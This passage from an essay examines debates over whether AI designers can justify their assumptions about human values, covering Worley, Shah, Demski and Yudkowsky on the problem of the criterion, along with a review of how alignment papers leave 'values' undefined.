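Worley answered that friends are safe only because they are not very good at getting what they want. He argued that a superintelligent friend would pursue a slightly wrong idea of the good so effectively that it would no longer be aligned. Shah asked whether it would be bad if a friend became ten times more intelligent. Worley expected that it would, and cited Stalin's collectivization of farms, Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan and Hugo Chávez's nationalizations. He thinks these rulers meant well but did great harm because they had the power to act on their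 mistakes. Shah replied that a well-intentioned superintelligence could also make mistakes, but that they were unlikely to be existential catastrophes. He also complained that Worley kept asserting, without argument, that small errors would grow under pressure. Three rulers are weak evidence, especially since people dispute how well they meant and, as Worley acknowledged, none of them was unusually good at foreseeing consequences.

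Shah also said that he judges his friends by much more than their behavior. He has a general model of how people work, and for an AI he would want to know what its training rewarded and how it answered hypothetical questions while it was still weak enough to understand. Worley took this as support, since it shows that behavior is not enough without normative assumptions. Both can be right, because Shah and his friends rely on shared assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect, but did not have to work them out first. The example is therefore evidence against needing an explicit theory, but not against needing assumptions. The example also applies to AI only if an AI could be like a friend, which designers would have to establish.

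Charlie Steiner objected that designers could trust an AI to discover the structure of human values, even if they could not verify the result, as long as the process was trustworthy. Worley did not exactly disagree, but he thought designers must understand enough about values to build a process they can trust. He did not know how much was enough, so he worked as if they had to understand everything. Under Steiner's proposal, designers could test a process on cases where people already agree about what someone wants, without having an answer for every case. They would still rely on their judgments about those cases and on the process continuing to work where they cannot check it.

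Iason Gabriel proposes that designers look for a fair way to choose principles when people reasonably disagree, rather than for the true moral theory (quoted in an article review of *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*). Designers would then not need to know which moral theory is true, but they would still need some view of what makes a way of choosing fair.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values do not define a single, unchanging target, and proposes calling a system aligned only relative to a target that someone has specified. We can then test alignment, at least in principle, but the choice of target is left to whoever specifies it.

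### What researchers take as given

Alignment researchers seldom specify the target in much detail. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described "values". In 82 percent, preferences stood in for values, and 90 percent treated values as measurable.

The 79 percent figure is approximate. The reviewers agreed about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is not much better than chance given how common one of the answers was. They also drew their sample from papers that cite four influential works, most of them about training on human feedback, so the sample probably overstates how much the field relies on preferences.

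An approach that leaves values undefined still makes assumptions about them. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper in which Jan Leike and others describe their approach as neutral about ethical theories and users' preferences, provided that people supply enough feedback. But feedback is behavior too, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no amount of it will show which ratings express a person's values and which are mistakes. The OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions were more careful, writing that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not with human values more broadly. In a 2023 paper, Collin Burns and others explicitly assumed that a superhuman AI researcher could be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling the hard philosophical questions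 about values, which is close to Shah's position.

Many researchers adopt a short written standard instead, most often Anthropic's, under which a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Critics can at least see the assumptions behind a written standard, and some have argued that "harmless" is too vague to apply consistently. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method made them value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated. An evaluator would first have to ask whose values the claim was about, and in 91 percent of the papers in the review, the researchers did not specify whose values they meant.

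## Must the starting assumptions be unjustified?

Designers have to assume something about values, but they can still have good grounds for what they assume. Worley denies this for starting assumptions. In a discussion under his 2021 essay, he wrote that anyone who uses a formal system to decide what to believe has to ground it in an assumed foundation that is not justified. He was replying to the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who had put similar reasoning into mathematical form and drawn a different conclusion.

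### Two conditions on justification

Demski starts with the set B of everything a person believes. B can include statements of probability, such as that the chance of rain today is below 40 percent. For each belief x in B, J(x) is the set of beliefs that together justify x. J(x) contains only members of B, because people should believe their own justifications. Demski then adds two conditions:

- The support condition: J(x) is never empty, so every belief has a justification.
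- The ending condition: any non-empty group of beliefs from B includes at least one that no belief in the group helps to justify. This rules out circles of justification and chains that go back forever.

Suppose that B contains three beliefs, a, b and c. By the ending condition, at least one of them, say c, gets no support from a, b or c. But J(c) can contain only a, b and c, so it is empty, and the support condition fails. The same reasoning works for a set of any size, so no non-empty set of beliefs meets both conditions.

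Each classical response to the problem gives something up. Let a be the belief that Maria, who asked for privacy, wants it; b the belief that people who ask for privacy usually want it; and c the belief that people usually want what they ask for. A methodist justifies a by b and b by c, but leaves c unsupported, which violates the support condition. A particularist violates the same condition by leaving a unsupported and using cases like Maria's to justify b and c. A coherentist uses c to support a and beliefs like a to support c, which is circular and violates the ending condition. Someone who accepts an endless series of reasons also violates the ending condition. Only a thoroughgoing skeptic can keep both conditions, by having no beliefs.

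The theorem matters because each condition seems plausible on its own, though Demski does not find it interesting as mathematics. He thinks their inconsistency discredits the conditions, and that beginning philosophers should learn about the regress as a warning against naive assumptions about justification. He complained that Worley seemed to find the conditions sensible while accepting an argument that they are inconsistent. If the support condition is a mistake, a belief can lack support from other beliefs without having anything wrong with it.

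This removes one reason for calling starting assumptions unjustified but does not show that they are justified. If people could drop the support condition whenever they liked, they could assume anything, and if they could drop the ending condition, any circle of beliefs could justify itself. Someone still has to say which unsupported beliefs or circles are acceptable.

### Can anything besides a belief justify a belief?

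Demski's setup also assumes that only beliefs can justify beliefs. If J(c) is empty, no belief supports c, but something else might, such as the wish itself in Chisholm's moon example or the experience of seeing in Alston's goldfinch example. On both accounts, a belief can be a starting point and still be justified.

A commenter on a January 2022 post by Worley had warned about overlooked premises of this kind. The commenter knew of no accepted mathematical framework in which anyone had proved the problem of the criterion unsolvable, and thought that impossibility arguments in ordinary language tend to contain hidden premises. For example, the commenter said that for most of the twentieth century nearly everyone accepted that no analysis of correlations could reliably establish causes. But the usual arguments considered only two variables, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others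 showed that three or more can be enough.

Suppose that rain and a garden sprinkler occur independently, but wet grass is correlated with both. If wet grass caused rain, the sprinkler would also be correlated with rain, because it is correlated with wet grass. It is not, so wet grass does not cause rain. This inference still assumes that no influences cancel each other out exactly. Pearl's work is therefore a good reason to distrust informal impossibility arguments, but it does not show that we can do without assumptions. Another commenter, TAG, replied that mathematics is not exempt from the problem of the criterion either. Demski offered his theorem in the same discussion, though he thinks it falls far short of capturing everything people mean by the problem.

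Chisholm and Worley disagree about whether starting points have any justification of their own. Worley describes particularism as declaring particular things true "by fiat" and taking them on faith, whereas Chisholm's particularist already knows them. Worley paraphrases Chisholm as saying that the main merit of particularism is that we know things despite the problem. If that is right and knowledge requires justification, at least some starting points are justified.

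Worley's argument does support the weaker claim that nobody can defend every starting point to a determined doubter without relying on something the doubter rejects. Chisholm and Alston both accept this. To conclude that the starting points are unjustified, Worley also needs the premise that a belief is justified only if the person who holds it can defend it in this way. Alston gave reasons to reject that premise. Still, his account would not reassure a designer much. If a belief is justified because it has the right source, a designer whose judgments about values come from a bad source may feel just as confident as one whose judgments come from a good source.

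### One problem or several?

Demski's wider complaint is that Worley conflates several problems. He distinguishes the question of whether we can know anything with certainty, the regress, the empirical question of where knowledge comes from, and the normative question of what we should believe. For the empirical question, circularity just provides more data, since a theory of how the brain learns should also explain how people learned neuroscience. A theory that every concept needs a cell present from birth does badly on this test, because people would have to be born with a cell for the concept of that theory.

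Worley had said that the problems of induction, perception, causality, metaethical uncertainty and others are the problem of the criterion in disguise. Demski objects that this tempts people to apply an impossibility proof for one problem to the rest. His own theorem, for example, does not prove that it is impossible to find out what Maria wants. Neither does Armstrong and Mindermann's, which covers only the evidence of her behavior.

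The demand for certainty is the easiest one to drop. Demski points out that people who think in probabilities can agree with the skeptic that nothing is certain and carry on. Giving up certainty does not answer the regress, because his theorem also covers beliefs about probabilities. It also leaves open the choice of a starting point, and the same evidence can lead to opposite predictions depending on that choice, as Eliezer Yudkowsky shows in his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. Someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the urn's maker picked a random number between 0 and 1 as the fixed chance of drawing red, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn started with ten red balls and ten white ones, the chance is 7/11, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red.

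More evidence can reduce doubt about an urn's contents. For example, an eleventh red ball would prove that the urn did not start with ten. A designer can express doubt about the tea drinker in probabilities, but watching the drinker have more cups of tea would not reduce that doubt.

Giving up certainty is more useful to an agent that can rewrite itself than to a person. Demski points out that people who cannot justify their knowledge do not lose it, because they go on thinking as they did before. A machine that could change its own code might lose it. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so a machine that demanded such a proof could never fully trust its own reasoning. Demski says there is no equivalent theorem for probabilities, and he thinks this largely solves the problem for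 agents that accept some risk of error. Worley at first struggled to see why Löb's theorem mattered, and wondered whether it was related to his original question of how to verify that another agent shares your values.

### Do we need to know or justify a criterion?

A reader of Worley's October 2021 essay questioned whether we have to know a criterion to use it. A machine that predicts by Solomonoff induction has to know its observations, but it doesn't need beliefs about the rule that turns them into predictions. The rule can be part of how the machine works, and if the rule is good, the machine's beliefs will be too. The reader offered this more as a reply to Worley's wording than as a solution. Worley agreed that the essay's three-part statement of the problem was probably misleading.

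The point is similar to Alston's, and it is right about the machine. But designers choose the rule and need some reason for choosing it. An AI could treat people's considered requests as better evidence of their values than their impulses without ever representing that assumption, though its designers would still have to decide that the assumption was a good one.

A commenter called clone of saturn questioned the demand for justification, arguing that people develop the idea of truth as they grow up because it helps them understand the world and communicate. They do not start life with an empty box labeled "truth" that they have to fill before they can think. Clone of saturn saw no harmful circle in this and asked what would be wrong with doing something without justification. Worley replied that the problem comes back if we talk about knowledge, belief or prediction instead of truth. TAG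 thought clone of saturn had found a modest way of dealing with the problem but had not shown that there was no problem.

Clone of saturn's point is especially plausible for simple preferences. Another commenter on LessWrong, where these discussions took place, pointed out that there is not really a justification for disliking melted ice cream, and someone who dislikes it without one has made no mistake. But a designer who believes that this person dislikes melted ice cream does need evidence, because the belief could be false. People also ordinarily want justification when they disagree or when a mistake would be serious, as it could be with a powerful AI, but the reasons they want do not have to satisfy every possible doubter.

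### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky begins with the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. He believes this because it has risen on thousands of days, but then he has to explain why the future should be like the past. He asks why, if he can stop at an unjustified assumption, he can't assume anything he likes.

His answer is to keep examining the assumption with the mind he has. To decide whether to trust Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple theories, he asks how well it has worked and whether the universe seems like a place where it would work. To decide how far to trust his brain, he considers how it evolved. This gives him specific reasons for doubt, since natural selection did not design brains for mathematics, but it also explains how brains could work at all. If a principle fails, he changes it and re-examines everything using the new one. He can't do this from outside his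 own mind, and even a decision to trust a computer program would be his own.

This procedure is circular, but Yudkowsky does not accept every circular argument. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. A reader who believes both claims is consistent, but cannot explain how the paper could have come to match the atom. If this kind of argument worked, people could learn physics without observing the world. Yudkowsky can explain how his brain came to match the world, because natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before.

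The account relies on the kind of reasoning it is meant to support, so it is epistemically circular in Alston's sense. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who expect whatever has worked to stop working. When asked why they keep using a method that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before. Their method passes its own test, so passing its own test cannot be enough to make a method good. TAG concludes that Yudkowsky has not justified our ways of thinking, only told us that we might as well stick to them. Demski disagrees, because Yudkowsky allows us to change any of them. But Yudkowsky leaves it to common sense to tell good circles from bad ones, and Demski grants that the essay gives no reliable way to do so.

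His evolutionary argument is also weaker for values than for predictions. An animal that is wrong about where predators hide is likely to die, but natural selection favors whatever values lead to more descendants, whether or not they are good ones. This weakness matters more if designers want an AI to do what is morally right than if they only want it to follow the values people actually have, wherever those came from.

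Worley thinks Yudkowsky's approach is basically right, but worries that people will use practical success as an excuse to stop asking questions. In the discussion of *Outline of Metarationality*, someone asked him what he disagreed with in the essay, and he answered, "None especially I think". Yet Yudkowsky insists everything needs justification, without exception, and thinks some justifications unavoidably go in loops, while Worley thinks a loop leaves the assumption unjustified. In practice, both would use their best current assumptions and keep checking them.

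### Unjustified, arbitrary and unrevisable

An assumption is unjustified if a person has no good grounds for it. It is arbitrary if she chose it without considering whether it suits any purpose, and unrevisable if nothing could lead her to give it up. An assumption can have one of these properties without the others. A scientist may start with a guess she has no good grounds to believe, but choose it because it is easy to test and drop it if it fails. Someone else may have excellent grounds for believing that two and two make four and be unable to imagine giving up that belief.

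Worley says that starting assumptions are unjustified, but he does not think they are arbitrary or unrevisable. In October 2022, he complained that readers kept thinking he had called truth arbitrary. He had only called it contingent, meaning that it depends on other things, such as people's motivations. He thinks that causes and purposes heavily constrain what people believe. A commenter called cousin_it says that all reasoning needs some basis but doubts that it always needs a purpose, since proving theorems in arithmetic, for example, requires axioms but no further aim.

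Another reader, Chris Hibbert, recommended the view of W. W. Bartley, a student of Karl Popper. Bartley held that we should criticize all our beliefs, including this one, and keep those that survive. Matt Goldenberg objected that we need some criterion to criticize them by. Worley agreed, but added that people can take an assumption on faith to get started and change their minds later. So even if designers cannot justify their first assumptions about values, they can still have reasons to choose some over others, and can replace them.

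### When people start from different places

TAG points out that if each person accepts only what fits with their existing beliefs, people who start with different beliefs can end up disagreeing. Suppose one woman is sure a pig's suffering matters as much as a human's, and another is sure it matters much less. They may still disagree after each has adjusted her principles and her judgments about cases until they are consistent. A coherentist who asks only for consistency would then have to say that both are justified.

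Demski replied that no theory can guarantee agreement on the truth in every case, because information is limited. Some mathematical statements, for instance, are undecidable even with infinite time to think. He therefore thought it unfair to reject coherentism for lacking this guarantee. TAG answered that agreement is still desirable even when it is unavailable, and compared lowering the standard to drawing a target around the spot where the bullet landed. Yoav Ravid was willing to drop the requirement that everyone be able to agree. TAG warned that he would then also have to stop treating his own side's views as obviously right and the other side's as indefensible.

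Coherence can justify a belief without guaranteeing that people will agree on it, so a designer can be justified in an assumption about values that other people are equally justified in rejecting. More facts may not resolve the disagreement. In an example from Worley's October 2021 essay, Alice accepts everything Bob tells her about the health benefits of vegetables but still won't eat them because she dislikes the taste. An AI can handle this disagreement by giving Alice and Bob different meals. It can't do the same for two people who disagree about whether it should approve a pig farm. Showing that one person's view is justified would not settle whose view the AI should follow.

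### Worley's later position

In the January 2022 post, Worley argued that the problem of the criterion is no longer open, because philosophers have shown that it can't be solved. He compared it to the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and we accept this as the answer even if we don't like it. But Alan Turing proved that result about precisely defined programs, and there is no comparable proof for everything Worley includes in the problem of the criterion. Demski's theorem rules out one combination of conditions, and anyone who rejects one of them can avoid the result.

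Worley later conceded some of this to Demski. He said he had been too excited when he wrote the 2021 essay and had confused the problem of the criterion with "fundamental uncertainty". He uses that term to mean that uncertainty is part of our situation in the world and that all knowledge depends on a purpose. He now explains it with feedback circuits. A circuit has to compress information into a signal, and what it keeps depends on what the circuit is for. A thermostat may register only whether a room is too cold. Demski thought this explanation would meet less resistance. But it supports a claim about limited information, and a belief based on limited information can still be justified.

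Worley also admitted that when he wrote the essay, he could not see how people could know things they could not formally justify. He said he now better understood that people can know something without believing that their knowledge is justified. This brings him much closer to Chisholm and Alston, although he still wrote of "unjustifiable assumptions" in June 2026.

Worley developed the idea of fundamental uncertainty into a book, posting draft chapters online between 2022 and 2024. In *Uncertain Updates May 2026*, he announced that it would come out in print and as an ebook on May 15. *Fundamental Uncertainty* (Worley, 2026) still traces our uncertainty about truth to epistemic circularity and the problem of the criterion. By early 2025, Worley was describing his AI safety institute as dormant, but the publisher's description of the book lists the existential risks of AI among the hard problems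 it addresses, alongside the culture war and the "meaning crisis".
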